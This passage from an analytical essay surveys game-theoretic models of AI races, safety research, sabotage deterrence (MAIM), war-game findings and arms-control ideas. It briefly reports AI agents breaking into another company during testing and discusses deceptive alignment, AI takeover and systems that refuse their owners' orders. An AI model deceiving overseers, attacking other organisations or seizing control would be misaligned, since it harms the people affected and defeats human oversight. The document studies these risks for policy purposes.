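3. The state that deploys the more capable version gets the first shot, and a coin toss decides if they are equal. A shot can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If it fails harmlessly, the other state gets its shot, if it is deploying.
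4. The risk of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys. Full deployment is riskier than partial deployment. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it wins without risk once it gets a shot.

The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them, a number between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, both get −1, so each would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

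In the worked example, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each has a 25 percent chance of learning more after a round. Partial deployment carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. What varies is the risk of full deployment, and solving the game gives these results:

| Risk of each full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
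|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | deploys fully | deploys fully | deploy fully | 11% |
| 16% | deploys fully | deploys fully | deploy fully | 17% |
| 18% | deploys partially | waits | deploy fully | 9% |
| 25% | waits | waits | deploy partially | 4% |

Below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard holds back because its only option is a full deployment and it would rather wait and learn. This allows the leader to use its weaker version.

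Above 20 percent the leader waits too, even though the weaker version is no riskier than before. If the laggard catches up, the tied rivals would now both choose the weaker version instead of the stronger one, so the leader has less to fear from a tie and can wait for level 3.

The table, read from the bottom up, shows what safety research might do. If researchers cut the risk of full deployment from 25 percent to 16 percent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from 4 percent to 17 percent. Both states are worse off, with the leader's expected payoff falling from −0.10 to −0.18 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41. This happens even though both states act rationally. Mistrust doesn't explain it either, because Stafford and colleagues always pick the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several.

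Autonomous weapons may be a case in which making AI safer makes a race more dangerous. Major armies have refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear that a machine with no human in the loop would kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Some experts expect such weapons to eventually make fewer errors than people. Before then, governments may decide after partial progress that the weapons are safe enough to use, even though substantial risks remain.

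### When safety gains do help

When the risk of full deployment is below 17 percent in the example, both states already deploy everything they have. They cannot respond to a safety gain by deploying more, so each percentage point off that risk takes about one point off the chance of disaster. Safety work eventually made flying safer for the same reason.

That point comes sooner between bitter enemies. If enmity is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the laggard holds back only when full deployment carries a risk above about 31 percent, so safety research starts to reduce the chance of disaster once the risk falls to 31 percent rather than 17. This is because states that hate to lose deploy dangerous versions that calmer rivals would leave alone, which also raises the peak chance of disaster from about 18 percent to 33. Safety gains are dependable below 31 percent risk only because these states have so little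 caution left to lose.

When rivals are less hostile, a safety gain has to be much larger to reduce the chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.3 and a starting risk of 25 percent from full deployment, the race has a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster. Even if researchers cut the risk of full deployment almost to 5 percent, the risk of the weaker version, the chance of disaster would rise above 5 percent, because both states would now deploy fully every time. To bring it below 4 percent, researchers would have to make the weaker version safer as well.

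Stafford and colleagues find the same rise and fall when they relax their simplifying assumptions, so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, there are more than two states, or no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. They prove it for tied rivals under certain conditions, including a low enough risk from partial deployment, but rely on numerical calculations for a leader and a laggard. The model does not estimate how large the effect would be in a real race.

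### Waiting for safety to catch up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result about safety progress in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written shortly after Amodei's call to pace the frontier. They ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that neither company controls. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the safety threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both companies share a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk does not fall as the company moves further above the threshold. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the risk immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

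A company's profits grow with its own progress, at a rate α when it races, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. The analysis compares two patterns of behavior, racing and pacing. In racing, both companies go at full speed forever. In pacing, companies that are level and at the threshold move forward at the speed of safety. If one falls behind, it races, and the leader decides when to stop and let it catch up.

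The arithmetic is simplest if the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Profits grow at α − β if both companies race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but brings the yearly risk of disaster. If the risk is smaller than that gain, pacing cannot last, because either company would do better by racing forever.

If its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows down gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth while the rival keeps its pace. If the risk is larger than that, the leader still gains from slowing down for a while, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the risk is between the two values, either pattern can last, as in a stag hunt.

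Suppose that by racing, a company adds 50 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 25 points off its rival's. The yearly risk of disaster above the threshold is 10 percent.

| Speed of safety, as a share of full racing speed | Only racing if the yearly risk is below | Only pacing if it is above | Result at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | only racing |
| 75% | 6.25% | 12.5% | both possible |
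| 90% | 2.5% | 5% | only pacing |

Faster safety progress favors pacing because a company gives up less by waiting. If safety advances at 90 percent of full speed, a company that keeps to that pace gives up only a tenth of its possible progress, so even a modest risk from going faster makes pacing worthwhile.

This result is limited because pacing in the model requires companies to start near the threshold. If capability is already far ahead of safety, even companies playing the pacing strategy will race, since pausing would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger remained. Nobody knows where the threshold is for real AI systems.

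The proof also assumes that risk rises at a constant or slowing rate with distance from the threshold. Faster safety progress can reduce danger by keeping racing companies closer to the threshold, where racing is safer. Fudenberg and Koh show that under their assumption this effect is weaker than the opposing one. It can be stronger if companies care little about the distant future and risk accelerates with distance, so that slightly unsafe systems are almost harmless and very unsafe ones are deadly. Many accounts of losing control of AI describe risk that accelerates in roughly this way.

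### Progress that a rival cannot see

In the middle region, the threat of a race can keep both companies at a safe pace. Each keeps to that pace as long as the other does, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. This works only if each company can detect a breach soon enough, which may be difficult because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it. A company that cheats can race unnoticed for the whole lag, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival cannot close. In the table row where a company developing safely moves at 75 percent of full speed, each year of lag gives the cheating company a lead worth a quarter of a year's progress.

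Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. If companies discount future profits by 30 percent a year, pacing in that row survives a lag of about seven years when the yearly risk is 10 percent, but only about 13 months when the risk is 7 percent. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with a very short lag.

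Companies can therefore gain from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators the access that employees have, would be roughly such a commitment, so it is more useful than its modest wording suggests. It would not help if the companies were already in the racing-only region.

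The model may understate the case for openness because it assumes that a system is dangerous only after deployment. Systems can also cause harm during testing, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Why the two models seem to disagree

Stafford and colleagues warn that safety gains can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress helps to prevent one. They mean different things by safety. In Stafford and colleagues' game between states, a safety gain makes it less risky to deploy a powerful system now, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's game between companies, it shortens the wait until a powerful system is safe.

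The two models give the same result when the same change is made to both. For the companies whose safety threshold moves at 75 percent of full speed, pacing is possible and carries no risk when the yearly risk above the threshold is 10 percent. If researchers cut that yearly risk to 5 percent, the companies can only race, and the chance of a disaster reaches 50 percent within 14 years. Fudenberg and Koh state the general result that higher risk favors pacing.

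If the states face a 16 percent risk from full deployment, doubling the chance of learning more after each round from 25 to 50 percent makes waiting worthwhile for both the laggard and the leader. The chance that the race ends in disaster then falls from 17 percent to about 6 percent, although no deployment has become any safer.

| Change | Game between states | Game between companies |
|---|---|---|
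| The most powerful systems become less risky to deploy | more danger if rivals were holding back, less if they were not | favors racing |
| Knowledge of how to make systems safe grows faster | can favor waiting | favors pacing |

The models still differ substantially in how safety improves. In the model of companies, safety advances whatever they do, so waiting always brings them closer to it. In the model of states, learning depends on luck, and a state that waits may see its rival reach mastery first. Real safety research probably falls between the two. Outside researchers can make progress during a pause, but, as Amodei pointed out, they can learn some of what they need only by studying very capable systems.

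### Does alignment research fuel the race?

The dispute over alignment research is mostly about which of these two things it does. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) is an example of such research. It describes a method for finding a concept such as honesty in a language model's internal activity. The researchers give the model pairs of inputs that differ in how much of the concept they involve, record the internal activity for each, and find the main direction in which the pairs differ. They can then monitor activity along that direction to detect lying, or shift it along that direction to make the model more honest. The approach raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

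The paper ends with a risk sheet, a questionnaire on how the research could affect the chance of a catastrophe. In response to a question about how the work might make things worse, Zou and colleagues say that people may worry less about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. They write that worrying less "may encourage AI developers or countries to race more intensely".

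Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards and governance, takes the worry much further. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said that he would halt research on making superintelligent systems do what their creators want. He compared its effect to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people used the engines more. A company is more likely to build a very powerful system if it can do so at less risk, and Casper stressed that this holds even if the reduction in risk is real. He added that such research lets companies claim to be solving the safety problem while avoiding harder questions about their business. He exempts research that removes dangerous abilities from a model, because it makes the model less powerful.

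Guest and colleagues describe several other ways in which alignment work could speed up a race:

- It makes systems more useful. Customers pay more for them, and the developer can spend the money on training the next system.
- Research into how models work can suggest better designs. One team that extended the amount of text a model could handle credited such research for the idea.
- Talk about the dangers of AI advertises its power. Worry about those dangers was part of the reason for founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
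- Methods that work on today's systems may create false confidence about tomorrow's. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been lucky that Microsoft failed to tame its Bing chatbot in 2023, since the failure alerted people to the problem and did little harm.

False confidence is most dangerous when people overestimate how much safety has improved. In the single-lab model with k = 0, meaning the lab values life without AI and a catastrophe equally, doubling the amount of safety work leaves the chance of survival at 37 percent. If the lab believes the same work has made AI four times as safe, it quadruples capability, and the chance of survival falls to 14 percent. A lab that always overestimates safety by the same factor is in more danger throughout, but safety work does not increase that danger.

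Despite this list, Guest and colleagues conclude that alignment work is extremely valuable and that its side effects are manageable. The simplest argument for their view is that alignment methods directly reduce accidents. Zou and colleagues make this argument on the same risk sheet, saying that their method makes deceptive alignment less likely. They add that it nudges a fixed model rather than making the model broadly more capable.

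Control methods that need little work also reduce the trade-off between safety and performance. A developer who must give up half a year to make a system safe has a strong reason to skip the work when a rival is close. If the same safety takes a week, skipping it gains almost nothing. OpenAI's tuning of GPT-3 shows that controlling current kinds of system can take this little work. Neither formal model represents this benefit well. In Stafford and colleagues' model, deploying a safer version means deploying a weaker one, and in the other, companies do no safety work at all.

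A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that risk compensation requires restraint. If companies are already moving as fast as they can, they have no caution to give up, and safety work is simply good. The commenter saw little restraint at the time. The author agreed but expected more restraint once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with serious risks.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 suggest that this has begun. Companies that stop training because their agents have attacked other firms might resume sooner if they had a partial fix. But the pauses were short, and most of the pressure to go fast has nothing to do with how safe the systems are. For now, Casper's argument probably applies to a few decisions about the riskiest things companies dare to do, not to alignment research as a whole. The argument would be stronger if rivals agreed to slow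 down, because a partial fix could then undo much more restraint.

One experiment gives some support to the view that fear of the technology only partly determines how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. If governments behave similarly, a new alignment method may change their conduct less than news that a rival has skipped a safety measure. However, the participants had far less at stake than a country does, so the result is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a real chance of catastrophe.

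### Which safety work to prefer

In the game between states, it is better to work on the safety of the weaker systems that rivals could use instead of their strongest ones. Suppose that full deployment carries an 18 percent risk, and researchers cut the risk of partial deployment from 5 percent to 2. Tied rivals can now settle on partial deployment, and the chance that the race ends in disaster falls from 9 percent to 3. *Notes on risk compensation* similarly recommends making the medium-sized system that a lab was going to release anyway much safer, without doing the same for the large one it was afraid to release.

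Stafford and colleagues also suggest that researchers sometimes withhold small safety gains for the most powerful weapons until they have enough to reduce the risk substantially. This advice would be hard to follow. Researchers seldom know whether a result is the last one needed, and withholding it stops others from checking it or building on it. The advice reverses when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they would deploy the weapon anyway and every safety improvement reduces the risk. A researcher who underestimated their enmity could therefore do harm by withholding results.

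For companies that might pace themselves, the most useful work quickly raises the threshold of capability that people can handle safely. A one-time advance also helps if it brings the threshold close enough to make a pause worthwhile. A patch that makes an insufficiently understood system fail somewhat less often does not raise the threshold, and it makes racing past the threshold more attractive. The effect of a method can depend on how developers use it. A reliable lie detector for AI models would raise the threshold if developers used it to decide which systems to keep off the market, but it would be a patch if they used it to justify releasing a system they still did not understand.

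Tests that measure how dangerous a system is avoid much of this problem, because they can correct overconfidence without making the system safer to deploy. The commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that much technical safety research already does this by giving rivals a shared understanding of the danger. That matters in a race because the least worried rival is most likely to press ahead.

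Rules can also stop developers from using a safety gain to build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues recommend licenses that let a regulator block a system whose risk is acceptable to its developer but not to society. They also recommend better security so that reckless groups cannot steal systems. A legal limit on capability works like the upper bound in the single-lab model, where safety work began to raise the chance of survival once the lab could not increase capability any further. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to set the limit by agreement.

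## Would full control end the race?

If every AI system were under full control, no race could end in a shared disaster. But states would have more reason to race than at any lower level of control. In the two-state model, if victory is worth 1, defeat costs 1 and building costs 0.1, the payoffs to the state choosing the row are:

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −1 |
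| Race | 0.9 | −0.1 |

With full control, a state gains 0.9 by racing, whatever its rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, so both race, and on average each ends up 0.1 worse off than if neither had. At 91 percent control, with a disaster that causes a loss of 9, a state racing alone could expect a return of only 0.1, barely enough to cover the cost of the system.

That looks like a small loss, but the model leaves out what the winner might do with its power and what the loser might do to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five kinds of catastrophe that advanced AI could cause. Reliable obedience would prevent only one of them, a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. The other four could happen with systems that did exactly as they were told:

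- A small group uses its AI to seize power or do enormous harm.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid change damages one institution after another until society can no longer recover.
- Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until they cannot take them back.

Full control makes it easier to seize power. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a fully controlled machine would not, so whoever commanded the machines would need fewer willing helpers. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power therefore applies most strongly when control is perfect.

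### Reasons to strike first

A state that expects to lose the race may attack before its rival finishes building its AI system. Suppose two states each hold half of something worth 100, and one will soon have an AI system that lets it take 95. A war now would destroy 20 and leave 30 for the laggard and 50 for the leader. Both would prefer a lasting deal that gave the laggard 40 and the leader 60. But once the leader has its system, it can break the deal and leave the laggard with 5, so the laggard does better by attacking now.

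The political scientist James Fearon described this in 1995 as a commitment problem: a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Full control does not solve it, because a leader may sincerely intend to keep the deal, but the system will also obey a later leader who orders it to break the deal.

Whether better control makes an attack more likely depends on what the laggard fears. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's project, it is worth launching when the laggard would lose less than half as much by attacking as it expects to lose from the project. In the worked example, the laggard fears both defeat and disaster at 91 percent control, and its expected loss from the project is 1.72. At full control it fears only defeat, and the expected loss is 1. The largest loss it would accept from attacking therefore falls from 0.86 to 0.5. So once a race has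 started, better control gives the laggard less reason to attack.

The result reverses if a failure would hurt only the owner. The laggard could then hope for the rival's system to fail, and each improvement in control would make the rival's project more threatening. Full control also makes war more likely than very poor control does, because if control were poor enough, nobody would start building and there would be no project to attack.

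*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on how serious this danger is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, expects substantial misuse and disruption even if users have perfect control of their systems. He thinks the usual reasons to doubt that states will strike first are weaker for AI. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up lines of communication, whereas an AI lead could transform the balance of power within weeks or months.

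Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, agrees that a preventive attack is the most likely way for an AGI race to cause a war, but points out that a state with a motive to attack must also decide that force is worth the risk. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. An attack would then destroy the work it hoped to copy.

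Mueller expects large attacks to be easier to deter than small ones. A country could not bomb American data centers anonymously, but it might corrupt software, sabotage a power supply or assassinate a researcher without anyone proving who did it. A state can protect itself by hardening its facilities, threatening to retaliate or reassuring its rival. These methods can conflict, because a state that makes its data centers impossible to attack also removes its rival's means of stopping it.

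### A deterrent based on sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed to turn this temptation to attack into a form of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning:

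1. A state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would use the system peacefully.
3. They could stop it. The data centers are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile.
4. States would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close, and each would hold back because it expected the others to act.

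The sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and missile strikes would be a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance what would provoke each step. Their main example of a line states shouldn't cross is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They also want states to let each other verify what they are doing and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

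Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would disable a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM therefore doesn't require the saboteur to survive a first strike, or the victim to know who was responsible for the sabotage.

Better control makes this threat less effective. Suppose a system costs 1 to build, a success is worth 10 to its owner, and a disaster is worth minus 10. Successful sabotage prevents both outcomes. At 60 percent control, a 50 percent chance of successful sabotage makes the project not worth starting. The required chance rises to 87.5 percent at 90 percent control and to 90 percent at full control. A 75 percent chance would therefore deter a state that doubted its control, but not one that was sure of it.

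Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made a related objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its program, because it would lose the program either by giving it up or by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. A determined racer would have to spend money and time on protection, and might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

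Other critics doubt that governments would act in time. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions the whole analogy with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could gain a decisive lead over a rival only months behind in AI, and that governments have the foresight to consider drastic measures. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that spies and military hackers already have orders to prepare for such work.

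*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies three conditions for stability under the threat of sabotage. States must be able to see each other's progress, they must be able to disrupt it, and a forbidden project must take long enough for them to respond. The conditions can conflict. Weak security lets rivals watch each other's projects, but it also lets other countries steal the models.

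These conditions may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centers unnecessary, so deterrence would slow development but not stop it. Projects could also become so secure against hackers and spies that only missiles could stop them. A state might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a temporary way to gain some years until states can build a more verifiable system.

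They also argue that many critics are really complaining about the race, since poor intelligence could provoke an attack whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is partly right, but a government that has publicly drawn a line has also staked its credibility on attacking when it thinks a rival has crossed it. Full control would probably also reduce support for such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a leader's allies would worry about a recursion, because they would suffer if the leader lost control. Without that danger, some of them might welcome the leader's victory.

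### What happened in simulated races

Players have acted out such races in *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what patterns they had noticed.

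In the games, companies usually raced, stressing safety to governments but often neglecting it internally. Players tended to split into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Better safety work would not remove that motive, because the losers were trying to stop a rival from winning. The facilitators say they grew considerably more worried about a war over AI as they ran the games.

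This is weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The findings are the impressions of the facilitators, who helped design the exercise. It starts from something like a race and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Players also lose nothing by starting a war in a game. The games did not isolate the effect of full control, because players had to worry about safety too. They are more useful for showing which moves occur to people under pressure than for estimating how often a real race would end in war.

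The same games give some reason for hope. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see one kind of agreement as critical, a guarantee that both democratic and undemocratic governments would keep their autonomy whoever won. They became more accepting of a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western states. In the two-state model, the harm a laggard would suffer in defeat drives it to attack, and a believable guarantee would reduce that harm. But deception was common in the games, and players found it hard to trust each other even after reaching an agreement.

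### How control could help rivals cooperate

A state can promise to limit its AI only if the AI will stay within the limits. With full control, a government that agreed not to let its systems attack power grids, for example, could be sure that they would not do so by accident. Rivals could also interpret an attack more easily, since it could not be a malfunction. They would still have to find out what orders the systems had received.

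*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that AI will first make it much easier to write provably secure software, which could then run inspections that reveal whether a state is keeping an agreement without exposing its other secrets. Later, AI could design and build defensive weapons on a large scale, making each side safer without threatening the other. These tools would be useful only if both sides trusted them, and a system that always obeyed its owner would lie to inspectors if told to. Inspectors would therefore need tools that neither side could secretly instruct.

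Checks on computer hardware depend less on trust. Each chip can do only so many calculations per second, and few companies make the most advanced ones. Brundage suggests that inspectors could add up a country's computing power, account for how it was used and look for any large amount left over. Special hardware might also certify that an AI system had not changed in certain ways since the last inspection. Brundage adds that knowing where a data center is isn't enough, because it looks much the same from outside whether its work is permitted or forbidden.

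In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about inspections. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are nearly identical and spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to detect cheating would also learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, for example by requiring separate hardware or a digital watermark. Members would have to follow the rules to get access to technology and markets. This would make military buildups easier to see but would not by itself stop them.

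Their proposal also assumes that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. A state about to gain permanent dominance would be much less interested in joining a cartel, and could do without access to the cartel's markets.

It is also unclear whether rivals should want to know who is winning. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states must guess at each other's abilities and may assume the worst. She argues that fast, visible progress could be safer than a long and murky race. Once built, AGI could simulate a crisis and show leaders how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* takes almost the opposite view. It argues that everyone has a reason to cooperate as long as nobody can be confident of winning, whereas a nuclear state that knew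 it was losing might resort to extreme measures. Such a state might set off a nuclear weapon high above its rival's coast, which would wreck electronics far inland without directly killing anyone.

Both could be right in different circumstances. Clear information should calm two states that turn out to be evenly matched, because neither has to prepare for a lead the other doesn't have. It could alarm a state that learns it is behind and about to lose. Kreps assumes that governments and companies would reveal a moderate amount about their progress, but a state with a decisive lead has the strongest reason to hide its progress.

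Control could also help a leader share its gains, since the leader could direct its systems to supply medicines or cheap energy to the rest of the world. But in the example of the broken deal, the laggard already knew that the leader could give it 40. It had no way to make the leader keep doing so. If the leader placed some of the computers that ran its AI in the laggard's territory before the race ended, the laggard could hold them as security. This would help only if the leader could not easily replace the computers or switch them off remotely.

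### Would winning be decisive?

Most of the danger under full control comes from the belief that the winner could dominate everyone else. If the loser could catch up a year later, it would have little reason to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. A state with an AI system at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15, but not necessarily a rival at level 29. The winner would need a long lead, and several things could shorten it:

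- Each advance at the frontier may cost more than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models.
- In 2025, AI companies had reached only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 means protection against the most capable states. A rival could steal a finished model.
- Military power depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which even very good designs do not produce overnight.
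- A rival that feared domination could sabotage or attack the project.

The games support part of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and that theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games.

Fearon adds that nuclear weapons would still protect a nuclear state that lost the race. To disarm it, the winner would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, in an operation it could never test. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner limited power to coerce a nuclear state, so the fear of losing does not justify panic or a preventive attack. His own theory explains how the prospect of a sudden shift in power can cause a war, but he doubts that AGI would bring such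 a shift between nuclear states. The argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

A small lead could still become decisive if AI improved itself very fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply, much as Scott Alexander did, that the leader would then be more likely to lose control. That is a good answer for a realistic race, but it doesn't apply under full control, where every new version of the AI would reliably obey. A self-improving system could then give its owner an enormous lead, provided rivals didn't steal or interrupt it first.

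Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of payoffs to show how their arguments change the race. Only the order of the numbers matters:

| Assumption | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favor racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence are available | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

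The race starts as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing stops being the dominant strategy once winning may not be decisive. But at that point a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains 1 by racing if its rival races. Mutual restraint becomes stable only in the last row, so their conclusion depends heavily on whether cooperation makes restraint more valuable. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race, because they think that certainty is unrealistic. In their view, a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

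Full control would undo part of this change, because racing would carry no risk of an AI takeover. But it would not restore the advocates' original payoffs if preventive war and misuse were still possible and victory was still uncertain. Leaders also act on their beliefs about the payoffs, which may be wrong. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military power, since a frightened rival may attack to prevent a victory that would never have been decisive. The American government would find this advice hard to follow, because AI companies have a strong incentive to tell investors how powerful their products will be.

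### Obedience and good conduct

"Alignment" can mean that an AI system obeys its owner, or that it also cares about everyone else. In his 2024 essay *If We Solve Alignment, Do We Die Anyway?*, AI safety researcher Seth Herd says he expects developers who solve alignment to use it to build AI that follows orders. Unless somebody prevents it, more and more groups will then own such systems. If the systems can improve themselves in secret, whoever attacks first will probably win, so even an owner who wants peace has to worry about the most aggressive of the others. Herd thinks the result could be a catastrophe even if every system obeys its owner.

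Herd's argument depends on attackers having the advantage. If defenders with similar AI could detect a hidden buildup or survive a first attack, an aggressive owner would gain much less by striking early. Fearon's points about nuclear retaliation weaken this argument, although the threat of retaliation offers little protection against a small group that has no territory to retaliate against.

An AI system that refused to harm other countries, whatever its owner said, would remove the laggard's reason to attack, but it would not end the race. In the two-state model, suppose defeat has a payoff of 0 because the winner's system will not hurt the loser. If victory is still worth 1 and building the system subtracts 0.1, a state gains 0.9 by racing alone and 0.4 by joining a rival's race. Both states therefore race, now for the prize rather than from fear of defeat.

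If the system also shared the gains equally, each state would receive 0.5 no matter which one built it. A state whose rival was already building would do better to save the 0.1 and wait. The race would end, and the states might argue over who should pay to build it. Obedience alone removes neither the fear nor the greed. A refusal to harm others removes the fear, and fair sharing removes most of the greed.

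Governments would be less willing to pay for such a system. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how strongly a military can object to a model that follows someone else's restrictions. States would also disagree about what counts as harm. A missile shield injures nobody, but it could leave a rival unable to deter an attack. The owner might consider a system useless if it refused to build a shield, while the rival might find a system that agreed to build one as threatening as a weapon.

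The rival would also have to trust the refusal. If the owner could retrain the system next month, its good conduct today would offer little reassurance. Inspectors would have to confirm that the refusal was real, that nobody could remove it and that the owner had no other system without it. Hardware that certified whether a model had changed might help with the second requirement, but it could not detect a secret copy in another data center.

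A system that refuses some of its owner's orders is only partly controlled under the definition used so far. But this doesn't necessarily make accidents more likely. The owner could give up the power to use the system against other countries and still be able to stop it at any time, including when it malfunctions. If two states both accepted this arrangement, neither could order its system to attack.

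## How do hostility, information, lead and number of rivals change the result?

At the same level of control, whether rivals race can depend on how bad defeat would be for them. Take two states with 70 percent control in the worked example, where victory is worth 1 and disaster −9. Suppose each thinks the other is as likely to race as to refrain. If defeat is worth −1, each does better to refrain. If defeat is as bad as disaster, at −9, each does better to race, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Making defeat this much worse lowers the level of control at which such states start racing from 82 percent to 60 percent. States that trust each other to refrain still hold back below 90 percent.

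The two-state model treats control as a fixed property of the technology. In several other models, each rival chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. In these models, partial control both results from racing and causes it.

### Giving up safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early model of this kind, which many later ones build on. It works as follows:

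1. Each team draws a capability at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everyone.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with carelessness. At μ = 1.5, the most skilled team possible is 1.5 points ahead of the least skilled, while a team gains 1 point by dropping every precaution.

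Any team could have full control in this model by choosing s = 1. It may choose less because safety costs speed.

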